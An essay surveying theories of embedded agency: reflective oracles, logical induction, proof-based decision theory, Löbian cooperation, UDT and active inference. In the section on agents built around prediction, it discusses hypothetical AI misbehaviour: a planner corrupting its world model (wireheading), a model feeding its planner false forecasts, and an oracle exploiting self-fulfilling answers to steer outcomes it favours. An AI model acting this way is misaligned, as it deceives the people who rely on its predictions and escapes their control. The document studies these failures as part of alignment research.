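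The oracles also fix the failure in the copying world. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) considers a predictor that combines all the hypotheses that programs with access to a reflective oracle can express. Kusum proves that this predictor learns any computable rule that covers only some of the bits in a sequence, such as "every even bit repeats the one before it", even if an adversary chooses the other bits.

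The proof uses a hybrid hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and uses the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. Those forecasts are computable with the oracle's help, so the hybrid is one of the predictor's hypotheses. The predictor can therefore do only a limited amount worse than the hybrid. They make the same forecasts for the uncopied bits, so they differ only on the copied ones. The total probability the predictor gives to the copied bits therefore can't fall to zero, as joint AIXI's can.

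Kusum extends this to rules that give probabilities, or only upper and lower limits on them. Such rules are simple cases of the "incomplete models" of Vanessa Kosoy, who later developed infra-Bayesianism. The expected number of forecasts that miss the permitted range by more than 0.1 is at most about 35 × (K + C), where K is the length in bits of the rule's shortest description and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. Another theorem shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. Roughly, if it keeps making forecasts of around 70 per cent, the predicted events happen around 70 per cent of the time.

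All of this is about prediction, and Kusum doesn't consider what an agent with these forecasts would do. The question about chance also remains open for the ordinary predictor, and the oracles don't remove the other two obstacles. Wyeth and Hutter think that AIXI with a reflective oracle is an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, but they call its need for unlimited computation a serious limitation. Such an agent fits into a world made of programs like itself if they all have unlimited computing time.

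### Prices for mathematical claims

Logical induction assumes that the agent has limited computation. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the agent's credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.1 means the agent will buy or sell the share for 10 cents. Each day the agent sets a price for every sentence, while a slow theorem-prover adds to the list of sentences known to be true.

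A trader is a strategy for buying and selling in response to each day's prices. It exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time (in practice, reasonably quickly) can exploit the market.

Suppose the agent keeps pricing shares in claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, where n is too large for anyone to calculate the digit quickly. About one claim in ten turns out to be true, so a trader who sells these shares receives 20 cents for each and pays out 10 cents on average. The trader can limit its losses by starting with small stakes while it builds a profit. The agent can avoid being exploited only by learning to price the shares at about 10 cents, which it can do long before it knows any of the digits.

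Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable agent can satisfy this condition. It helps with self-reference that a trader's orders must change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones can't switch abruptly at 0.5, so at some price in between it orders nothing. The agent can therefore look for prices at which traders have little to gain. A contrary program with a sharp threshold would leave the agent with no good answer.

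The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy it low and sell it high. In the limit, the prices satisfy the axioms of probability, and they lie strictly between 0 and 1 for any sentence that the theorem-prover can neither prove nor disprove. The agent learns accurate beliefs about its own current credences and learns to trust its later credences more than its present ones.

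None of this guarantees that an agent's credences are any good on a particular day, such as the morning a robot has to decide about an egg. A trader can make only a limited amount of money over any finite number of days, so we could replace the agent's prices for the first million days with nonsense and it would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it uses its resources inefficiently and the known bounds on how fast it learns are weak.

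### Changing one's mind without new evidence

In Bayesian updating, an agent observes something, becomes certain of it and keeps its conditional probabilities as they were. Unlike a Bayesian agent, a logical inductor often changes its credences because it has had more time to think. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski argues that such changes can be rational, developing a view that Richard Jeffrey held for other reasons.

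Jeffrey first dropped the requirement that observations be certain. Suppose the robot tests an egg in water, in a dim kitchen, and ends up 80 per cent confident that it sank. If its credence that the egg is good is still 0.95 given that it sank and 0.10 given that it floated, its new credence should be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78.

He then allowed the conditional probabilities to change too. Bayesians have a standard argument against this. If an agent plans to update in any other way, a bookmaker who knows the plan can offer it a Dutch book, a series of bets, now and later, that are sure to lose it money. *Radical Probabilism* points out that the bookmaker has to know in advance how the agent will update. Often even the agent can't know this, because it can't predict the result of a long calculation without doing it.

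This weakens a warning in MIRI's account that agents who don't update as Bayesians tend to end up in conflict with their future selves. An agent's present credence should still equal the average of the credences it expects to have later. If it charges 60 cents for a share today and expects to charge 80 cents tomorrow, someone can profit by buying today and selling tomorrow. Its credences also have to settle down eventually, and in logical induction they have to become calibrated, even if the truth was not among its original hypotheses.

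These constraints apply to the sequence of credences and don't determine which change to make next. Demski imagines an orthodox Bayesian complaining that nobody would design an AI this way, since a designer needs a rule for updating. Logical induction supplies a rule that the designer knows, though the agent can't foresee all its results.

### How much this solves, and where decision theory came in

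The contrary program reads a forecast of its own behavior and does the opposite, so no forecaster can predict it accurately. An embedded agent that fails to do so isn't making an avoidable mistake, and it is unreasonable to demand that it succeed. Reflective oracles and logical induction replace this demand with ones that an agent can meet, and both are progress. But reflective oracles allow the agent unlimited time to think, and logical induction guarantees no results by any deadline, so neither describes the beliefs of a robot with fixed memory and limited time to act.

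Both also leave out much of what MIRI includes under embedded world models. People think about tables and chairs instead of atoms, and switch between detailed and rough descriptions that may contradict each other. An embedded agent also has to work out which part of the physical world it is, so it has to connect its thoughts and sensations with physical events. A reflective oracle can answer questions about a program, but the robot would first have to find out which program it is.

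The LessWrong author could say that these results support working on belief, since the people who made progress studied belief directly. That seems right as far as choice rules are concerned, because the definition of a reflective oracle includes programs and probabilities but no utilities, and Kusum's theorems don't involve any choices by the predictor.

Decision theory helped raise the question of how an agent can hold beliefs about a world that contains it. Wyeth and colleagues begin with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's requirement that players maximise expected utility. To do that, each player needs beliefs about opponents who have beliefs about that player, and this circularity leads to the grain-of-truth problem.

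Logical induction draws more on decision theory, because its main condition is about bets. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that credences should obey the probability axioms because otherwise a bookmaker could construct a Dutch book. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that this requirement is too strict, since a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book by knowing a single logical fact that the agent doesn't. Their weaker condition covers only bookmakers with limited computing power.

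The betting in logical induction may be partly a way of talking about prediction. If the market gives heads a probability of 0.5 and a trader thinks it is 0.6, the trader can bet so that its money is multiplied by 1.2 on heads and 0.8 on tails, which are the ratios of its probabilities to the market's (0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5). The trader gets rich exactly when its hypothesis predicts better than the market. Kusum uses this correspondence to prove calibration, replacing each betting strategy with a rival hypothesis, so the proof doesn't require an agent that wants money. This makes the link with choice look less essential, though it doesn't establish that logical induction could do without its traders.

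The way Garrabrant and his coauthors worked gives the commenter better evidence. They say a major obstacle in studying logical uncertainty was that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution, which is close to the commenter's complaint about an "ill-posed problem". The shorter paper lists twelve desiderata, including that an agent's probabilities should be computable, calibrated and free of unfounded certainty. The algorithm is designed to meet only two of them, computability and resistance to Dutch books in practice, and the other ten follow from those two.

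This is a good example of stating the conditions an agent should satisfy before designing it. It counts as decision theory only if the term covers conditions on belief as well as on choice. The resulting algorithm doesn't make decisions, even about which question to think about next.

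## Decision theory without probabilities

The LessWrong commenter answered the complaint about belief by pointing out that some decision theorists study agents that act on mathematical proofs and have no credences, while others study agents that never update on evidence. If decision theory can do without Bayesian probability, a problem with the Bayesian concept of belief isn't necessarily a problem for decision theory.

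### Choosing by proof

In CDT, supposing that a robot pressed a different button doesn't change what the robot's copy does. Soares and Fallenstein would rather suppose that the robot's program gave a different output, which changes the output of every copy of the program. They call this kind of hypothetical a logical counterfactual.

Drawing a graph of these connections, like Pearl's causal graphs but with the program as a node, would require finding every place in the world where the program is running. A copy might be in another programming language. An opponent that matches the robot's choice 80 per cent of the time isn't a copy, but its choice still depends on the robot's program. Nobody has a general method for drawing such graphs, and Soares and Fallenstein use proofs instead.

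The proof-based agent starts with the source code of its own program, A, and of a world program, U, which runs A somewhere inside it and outputs a utility. It also has a list of its options, a list of the possible utilities, and the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs as numbers, so these axioms can prove facts about what programs output. The agent then does the following:

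1. It takes the best utility on the list, u.
2. For each option a, it checks whether the axioms prove "if A outputs a, then U outputs u".
3. If they prove this for some a, it outputs that a.
4. If they don't, it moves on to the next-best utility and checks again.

Suppose U describes the Prisoner's Dilemma between two robots that both run A. The highest utility is 3. If the axioms proved that pressing D gives 3, the robot would press D, its copy would do the same, and each would get 1, so the axioms would have proved something false. If the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only truths, no such proof exists. The same reasoning rules out any other proof that a button gives more than the robot would get by pressing it. The robot therefore moves on to 2. It follows from U's code that if A outputs C, both robots press C and each gets 2, so the robot presses C without needing a credence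 about its copy.

Nobody has to mark the robot's position in the world program U. If U contains a copy of the robot's program A in another language, a proof that the two programs give the same output is enough to identify the copy.

### Programs that read each other's code

Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, traces a related line of work to Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 considered programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. One of them cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. It does well against exact copies, but it defects if the code differs even trivially.

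A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict the opponent's move. But if both programs did this, each would have to simulate the other's simulation of it, and so on without end, so neither would ever make a move.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which presses C if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will press C against it. Vladimir Slepnev used a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 to show that two FairBots both press C against each other, although it looks as though they could also consistently both press D.

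Löb's theorem is that, for any sentence P, the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when they also prove P, even though the claim sounds trivial. So to show that P is provable, it's enough to prove this claim from the axioms.

To see why, assume that the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P". Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The axioms are strong enough to check proofs, so they also prove that L is provable. Together with L, this gives a proof of P, so by the assumption P is true. This shows that if L is provable, then P. That statement is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

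Now suppose that two people have each written a FairBot. Let A be "the first presses C" and B be "the second presses C".

1. If A is provable, then B is true, because the second FairBot responds to a proof of A by pressing C.
2. If B is provable, then A is true, for the same reason.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true.
4. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make it true, so by Löb's theorem "A and B" is provable.

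Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, presses C and gets 2. The argument still works if the programs are written in different languages, or if they check only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. If the axioms are sound, FairBot never presses C against an opponent that presses D.

FairBot misses some gains. Against a robot that always presses C, it gets 2 when it could get 3 by pressing D. Barasz and his coauthors therefore designed PrudentBot, which presses C only if it can prove both that its opponent will press C against it and that its opponent would press D against a robot that always presses D. (The second proof needs an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot presses D against such a robot only because there is no proof that the robot will cooperate, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists.) The table gives each program's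 payoff, including CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

| | Against an exact copy | Against FairBot | Against "always C" | Against "always D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column, but no program can do best against all possible opponents. For any program, somebody could write an opponent that presses D against that program and C against everyone else. Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot is good enough because such spiteful opponents are unlikely to arise naturally. So their reason for preferring PrudentBot is a judgement about what is probable, even though the program itself contains no probabilities.

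They claim to have shown only that this kind of cooperation is possible. In practice, agents can't count on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the proofs might take far too long to find.

### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can also make an agent take the smaller of two banknotes. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It searches for a long time for a proof that taking the five gives x and taking the ten gives y, where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. The world program outputs the value of whatever the agent takes.

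Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". Suppose P is provable. The agent will find the proof and take the five, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. So a proof of P would make P true. All this can be proved from the axioms, so by Löb's theorem P can be proved from them too. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the five.

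Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent's error is to treat P as a guide to what the ten *would* be worth. P is true, and thinking for longer won't help. The example counts against the claim on LessWrong that belief is the hardest part, because the agent has a complete and accurate description of its world and still chooses badly.

One repair is to have the agent "play chicken" with its axioms. Before doing anything else, it checks whether they prove that it won't take some option, and if they do, it takes that option immediately. Suppose they prove that taking the ten gives 0. The world program implies that taking the ten gives 10, so the axioms also prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The rule then makes the agent take it, which means the axioms have proved a falsehood. If the axioms are sound, there is no such proof, the rule is never triggered, and the only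 value the agent can prove for taking the ten is 10.

Searching from best to worst has the same effect without a separate rule. Anything follows from a false condition, so if the agent could prove that it rejects an option, it could also prove that the option gives the best utility on the list, and it would choose that option. Soares and Fallenstein credit this argument to Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*. The agent in that setting has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. Without one, an agent looking for a proof that doesn't exist might search forever.

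The repair works when an agent evaluates its own options, but it can fail when someone uses it to judge another program. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove from the axioms that the program never outputs Medium, and therefore that if it outputs Medium, the utility is 3. The procedure may therefore rank Medium as the best option. One could reply that a program with a fixed output has no options, just as a rock with "Low" written on it has none, but then we need to know how complicated a program must be to have them. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that provable implications are the right account of what would happen if a program gave a different output.

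Another suggestion is that a real agent would never be certain what it would do, if only because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent could be 95 per cent sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem and still make the same mistake within that 95 per cent. Uncertainty about hardware can also produce absurd comparisons. If an agent thinks it would turn right only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it will judge turning right by what a damaged agent would do next.

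Designers could force the agent to try each option occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns the results from experience. MIRI objects that an unpredictable act may have different results from the same act done as a policy. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the employer can read its code. The employer might overlook a small chance of a random theft, so the agent would learn that stealing is profitable. But the employer wouldn't hire a guard whose policy was to steal.

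The five-and-ten problem also arises for agents that use credences instead of proofs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a version in which the agent gets its credences from logical induction. The agent isn't guaranteed to learn to take the ten, because it never observes the results of actions it doesn't take.

Even when all its proofs are sensible, a proof-based agent can do badly because it predicts too well. In a game Slepnev described in 2011, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise both get nothing. A human player reasons that the agent will predict her choice and adapt to it, so she writes 9. The agent proves that she has written 9, and writes 1.

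### What the method takes as given

The agent in these examples has the whole program of its world, and the method doesn't explain how an agent smaller than its world could get that program. The agent also starts out knowing which code is its own. It can use proofs to find where that code runs, but a robot that didn't know its own program couldn't search for it.

Soares and Fallenstein deliberately set aside how an agent identifies its available actions and what counts as an observation. The method needs sound axioms and, in its original form, a halting oracle. They excuse the oracle because they are trying to define the best choice, not write a practical program.

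Leaving out probabilities is harder to justify when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the robot cook's world program leaves open whether the sixth egg is good. The robot then can't prove that breaking it into the bowl gives 6. It could instead look for proofs that an act gives at least a certain utility. From the omelette table, it could prove a minimum of 1 for the bowl, 3 for the saucer and 2 for throwing the egg away, so it would always use the saucer. But if 99 eggs in 100 are good, the bowl has an expected utility of 5.95 and the saucer only 3.99.

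The natural improvement is to have the world program compute an *expected* utility, as Soares and Fallenstein suggest. The robot could then prove that the bowl gives 5.95. But the designer would have to write the 0.99 into the world program, so the agent would avoid credences only because its designer had supplied them.

### Whether a proof is a belief

The LessWrong author could say that provability is a form of belief, since the agent acts on what it has proved much as a person acts on what she believes. When it takes U to be the program of its world, it in effect gives that hypothesis a credence of 1. If U is wrong, the agent will prove true theorems about a program that does not describe its surroundings, and it will act on them anyway. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly calls logical certainty "an illusion" and argues that proof-based agents must assume a prior over environments.

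The world program in the robot's memory has the same problem as the label "egg good". A proof relates strings of symbols to each other, but it doesn't connect any of them to an egg.

The commenter has a good reply. An engineer could check mechanically whether one string is a proof of another, without interpreting the machine's thoughts. Nobody had shown how to do the same for a credence of 0.6. FairBot's definition refers only to two programs, some axioms and a button, so Barasz and his coauthors can prove what will happen without deciding whether FairBot believes anything.

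Provability would also be an odd kind of belief. We expect someone who is certain of her beliefs to accept that if she believes P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of Peano arithmetic can accept this only for sentences it already believes.

The commenter seems right that the objection to Bayesian belief doesn't apply to these agents. They are a counterexample to the premise that decision theory ranks options by the agent's credences. But a broader objection still applies, because a proof-based agent needs an internal representation of the outside world. This requirement is easy to overlook in the program games because each player receives its opponent's actual code. A robot in a kitchen would have to work out the right program on its own.

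### Choosing a policy before looking

The commenter's other example was updatelessness. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, combining logical counterfactuals with the choice of a whole policy. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the choice of a policy with a blackmailer who can read an agent's code. The blackmailer will release a virus only if the agent is sure to pay. Once released, the virus will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. If the agent waits until the virus is out before deciding, it pays, because paying is cheaper. If it chooses a policy in advance, it chooses to refuse, so the blackmailer doesn't release the virus and the agent loses nothing.

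Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) is a harder test. Omega, an honest being that predicts people's choices perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and you will never see Omega again.

| Policy | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
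| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Someone who updates on the coin landing tails gives tails a probability of 1, so paying loses $100. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay. A UDT agent compares the policies using the probabilities from before the toss, and pays.

Many people find this absurd. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a gentler reading, in which the agent pays to cooperate with its past self. MIRI's card game is a more ordinary case with the same structure. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. She loses p² dollars. With a low card, she loses nothing if she shows it and 25 cents if she hides it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, and she will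 lose a dollar half the time. Hiding every card costs her 25 cents on average instead of 50, but it requires her to hide low cards even though showing them would save her money.

UDT doesn't update, but it still needs a prior. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the two 0.5s in the calculation came from. They came from what Omega said about the coin. If the prior probability of heads is p, paying is worth 10,000p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 1/101.

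The agent also needs a prior over the situations it might meet. One reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to people who would not have paid Omega. If the agent will meet one of the two, and the probability that it is No-mega is q, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000q. Paying is better only if q is below about 0.33. Defenders of UDT reply that once Omega has turned up, an agent has no reason to think No-mega is anywhere near that likely, which may be true but is itself a claim about credences.

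Some verdicts depend less on the prior. Suppose Omega asks you for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay either way end up $9,900 ahead, and people who would refuse either way get nothing, so the probability of heads doesn't matter. Paying still requires confidence that Omega is telling the truth.

The prior causes more trouble for an agent that has a lot to learn. According to LessWrong's page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (last edited by Demski in May 2026), UDT "in some senses, does not learn", because it keeps judging policies by its original probabilities. In a discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one participant argues that updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get stuck with a bad prior and fail to coordinate with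 one another. Since 2023 Demski and others have worked on versions that let some of the probabilities change.

Omega could also replace the coin with a distant digit of π and ask for money if the digit is odd. To be updateless, the agent must use the credence it had before it calculated the digit. Someone therefore has to decide how much arithmetic the agent may know when it chooses its policy. Garrabrant lists this as the second of his two obstacles, because logical induction gives no way to ignore the results of computations.

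Dai has become less confident in UDT. In 2023 he wrote that he was unsure whether it was even on the right track, and listed seven problems that he thought nobody had definitively solved. One is that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do. Another is how to define logical counterfactuals. A third is that CDT agents can do better than UDT agents when most of a population follows UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. Suppose nine in ten follow UDT and press C, while the rest press D. With random pairing and the payoffs above, the UDT agents average 1.8 and the CDT agents 2.8.

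A researcher working on infra-Bayesianism replied that the seven problems reduce to two unfinished pieces of research, and that progress so far supports the thinking behind UDT. Dai still considered most of the problems wide open. The researcher also argued that no prior is best in every world, so agents with different priors may reach different outcomes in the same game. Others thought the mixed population did not count against UDT, since any agent does well when others wrongly assume it will act as they do. In the more recent post *Coherent Care*, Demski still defends UDT's appeal without claiming that it is the perfect decision theory.

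### Reasons for simplifying so much

The commenter admitted that proof-based decision theory simplifies the problem "to a ridiculous degree", but thought this made some of the essential difficulties, such as self-reference, easier to examine. MIRI similarly defends the five-and-ten problem because the confusion appears even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum of money. MIRI doesn't expect intelligent machines to get into trouble by working out their own actions in advance.

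This seems a fair defence of the five-and-ten problem. If the agent had been unsure what the banknotes were worth, we might have blamed its beliefs for the bad choice. Removing that uncertainty shows a separate difficulty about what "would" means, which Garrabrant also found in agents that do have credences.

The method is less helpful for comparing that difficulty with the one about belief, because it gives the agent the true program of its world and so leaves out the difficulty of finding that program. The LessWrong author might say that proof-based decision theory makes progress by assuming away the part he or she considers hardest. The commenter could reply that physicists also began with frictionless planes and added friction later. But physicists had a way to add friction, whereas adding uncertainty about the world to decision theory brings back conditional probabilities, and with them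 EDT's problem of what to do when an action has probability zero.

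## Agents designed around prediction

A proof-based agent is given the program of its world and only has to choose an action. A designer could instead start with a machine that learns to predict its world, and ask what else it needs before it can act. The LessWrong author took this approach, as do researchers in active inference, a theory that began as an account of the brain. A group based mostly at Google has developed a third version, in which agents predict their own actions along with everything else. If prediction alone produced good choices, a designer wouldn't have to begin with decision theory.

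### Two optimisers in one machine

The machine in the LessWrong post has a world model, a procedure that updates the model, and a search function that looks for plans and scores each one by applying an explicit value function to the model's forecasts. According to the post, this machine contains two optimisers: the update procedure, which changes the model to match the world, and the search function, which changes the world to match the value function.

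Suppose the robot cook works this way and its value function counts omelettes. If the search function is much more capable than the model, it may find that the easiest way to get a high count is to corrupt the model, perhaps by taping a photograph of omelettes over the camera. AI researchers call this wireheading. If the model is much more capable than the search function, it may distort its forecasts so that the search function chooses actions that reduce the model's errors. An idle kitchen is easier to predict than a busy one, so the model could forecast that every omelette will burn, and the search function would then choose not to cook. The author calls this gaslighting.

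To prevent wireheading, the author would add "don't break the world model" to the value function. The author also makes a stranger proposal, leaving open whether it is a joke. Designers who want a machine to have some value robustly should put it in the world model. For example, they could force the world model to predict a clean kitchen floor and make it cleverer than the search function. The model couldn't reduce its error by changing that prediction, so it would mislead the search function until the robot mopped the floor. The author thinks people work like this, and that evolution makes us overrate ourselves so that we will improve.

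Several readers objected. One thought that any difficult goal already gives a machine a reason to keep its model accurate. Another distinguished between two goals. If the robot values the number on its omelette counter, tampering with the counter achieves its goal, and the designer made the mistake. If it values the number of omelettes that its *present* model predicts, it will reject the photograph, because that model predicts a covered camera and no omelettes. That reader allowed that the second goal might be missing something, but it removes the reason for wireheading without an extra rule about protecting the model.

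Others objected to treating the parts as rival agents. One reader imagined a machine whose search function wants to turn left, towards some paperclips, while its model wants to turn right and so invents a horde of zombies on the left. To do this, the model has to remember that there are no zombies, predict how the search function would react to various false pictures, and choose among them. The "world model" would therefore need an accurate world model and a planner of its own, and the same conflict could break out between those. Another reader compared this to explaining how a person sees by putting a smaller person inside the head.

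These objections seem right about a machine built from labelled parts. Its search function already has a decision rule, which is to take the plan with the highest value according to the model's forecasts. Moving a value into the model leaves that rule in place and adds a second one, because the model now needs a rule for selecting which falsehood to output.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

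A model can influence events without containing a planner if its forecasts affect the things they are about. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. The system only answers questions, but her investors will read the answer. If the answer is 0.1, they don't invest and 0.1 is correct, but if it is 0.9, they invest and 0.9 is correct. An answer of 0.8 would also be correct, though only precariously.

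The contrary program that did the opposite of every forecast left a forecaster with no correct answer. The founder's question has three. Each satisfies the condition

P(success | the system answers p) = p

and accuracy doesn't settle which to give. Suppose we score the system by the usual logarithmic penalty, −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. Its expected penalty is 0.50 if it answers 0.8, and 0.33 if it answers either 0.1 or 0.9. Training might therefore teach it to avoid 0.8, but the score is indifferent between a startup that probably fails and one that probably succeeds. Heitzig worries that a capable system could use this freedom to bring about outcomes it happens to favour, such as a world that is easier to predict.

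The LessWrong proposal would use the same freedom deliberately, by letting the designer pick the forecast. This works only for forecasts that come true when someone acts on them. If the designer forced the system to output 0.5, the investors would react and make the forecast wrong.

One precaution is to ask only what would happen if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that the founder is going to read it, so the answer would describe the wrong situation. His own proposal is to have the system report a set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the chance of success if the system announces the set C. The system reports the smallest C such that

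C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

Every subset of C that the founder might choose to believe then leads to a probability in C, and every probability in C results from believing some subset of C. To find C, the system starts with the chance of success if it declines to answer. It adds the chance of success that would result from announcing that number, then the chances that would result from announcing any subset of the numbers it has so far, and so on. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, although the system may reach it only in the limit.

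Suppose the chance of success without an answer is 0.4, and the system may report only intervals. Suppose also that a higher forecast never lowers the chance of success, and that announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing the numbers in it. Announcing 0.4 would discourage investors a little and lower the chance of success. Announcing that lower chance would discourage them further, and repeating this would bring the chance down to 0.1, where it would settle. The system therefore reports the interval from 0.1 to 0.4.

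The system has nothing left to choose, because the designer has already chosen this version over another that Heitzig describes. The other version includes every self-fulfilling number, which here would give 0.1 to 0.9. Heitzig calls the choice a real modelling decision. Both versions also need estimates of what would follow from answers the system never gives, and the system can check only the answer it gives. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

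A system that only answers questions can avoid having a decision rule by leaving the decision to its readers, but the robot cook can't. If it would put the egg in the bowl whenever it predicted doing so, and in the bin whenever it predicted that instead, it could report both possibilities but would still need a way to choose between them.

### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference describes agents that respond to a mismatch between their predictions and the world by changing either one. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it as a theory of the brain, and Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, explains how it applies to agents with a finite set of possible states. In active inference, an agent perceives by working out the causes of its sensations and acts by making its predicted sensations come true. For example, someone reaching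 for a cup predicts what her arm will feel like as it moves, and her reflexes contract the muscles until her sensations match the prediction.

The agent has a model p(s, o), which gives a joint probability to hidden states of the world, s, and observations, o. Updating exactly by Bayes' rule would require summing over every possible state of the world, which takes far too much computation, so the agent looks for a manageable approximation, q(s), that minimizes variational free energy. Free energy is never less than −ln p(o), the agent's surprise at what it observes, and equals it when the approximation is exact.

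Active inference suits an agent smaller than its world. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) argues that engineers should use it for robots, whose available power and computing time keep changing. In his design, a network of small local calculations does the updating, and the robot can interrupt it and act on a rougher answer. A reflective oracle and a logical inductor offer nothing comparable. However, De Vries gives no benchmark comparisons, so the advantage is still theoretical. He thinks a team of toddlers would probably beat the current world champions in humanoid robot football, which is a reason to try something new but not evidence for active inference.

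Preferences come in as a probability distribution over observations. For an animal, it describes the sensations the animal has when its body is working normally, such as those of a temperature around 37 degrees. The usual theory has the agent choose the plan π with the lowest *expected* free energy, written G. Kenny notes that the general principle behind the theory doesn't fix a precise definition of it. A common form is

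G(π) = Σ q(o | π) · ln[q(o | π) / p(o)] + E[H(o | s)]

Here q(o | π) is the probability the agent gives to observing o if it follows π, and p(o) is the preferred probability of observing o. The first term, often called risk, measures how far the forecast is from the preferred distribution. It is zero when they match. The second, called ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about what the agent will observe once the hidden state is fixed. It is high in a dim kitchen, where good and bad eggs look much the same. Rearranging the terms gives

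G(π) = −Σ q(o | π) · ln p(o) − I(π)

where I(π) is the amount of information the agent expects its observations to give it about the hidden state.

Suppose the robot cook's preferred distribution assigns probability 0.9 to seeing an omelette and 0.1 to seeing none. The robot has three plans, and it will see the result clearly, so there is no ambiguity.

| Chance of an omelette | Expected ln p(o) | Expected information | G |
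|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

The robot chooses the plan that fails one time in ten over the plan that always works, because the riskier plan exactly matches the robot's preferred distribution. An agent that maximised expected utility, with ln p(o) as its utility, would choose the certain omelette. A designer can fix this case by raising the preferred probability of an omelette to 0.999, which gives the certain omelette a G of 0.001 and the riskier plan 0.37. But she has to know that minimising G means matching the preferred distribution as well as pursuing its most likely outcomes.

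Judging by its formula, the theory seems to have renamed the "extrinsic ideas about goals, rewards or utility functions" that Kenny says it doesn't use to account for action. We can turn any utilities for a finite set of observations into a preferred distribution by making p(o) proportional to e^u(o). The expected value of ln p(o) is then expected utility minus a constant. The theory also still separates beliefs from goals, because G compares two distributions. If the fridge is empty, the robot has to give a low probability to seeing an omelette unless it goes shopping, but a high *preferred* probability to seeing one. It needs both distributions, because the preferred one gives it a reason to go to the shop but doesn't let it work out that it has to.

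The information term gives an agent a reason to explore that utility alone does not always provide. The LessWrong post notes that a machine rewarded only for accurate prediction might cut off its senses, and suggests rewarding it for finding surprising stimuli. An active-inference agent has two reasons to leave a dark room: it may learn something outside, and its preferred distribution gives little probability to the sensation of starving. An expected-utility maximiser also seeks information that would help it choose, so the extra term matters mainly when the information would not help it choose.

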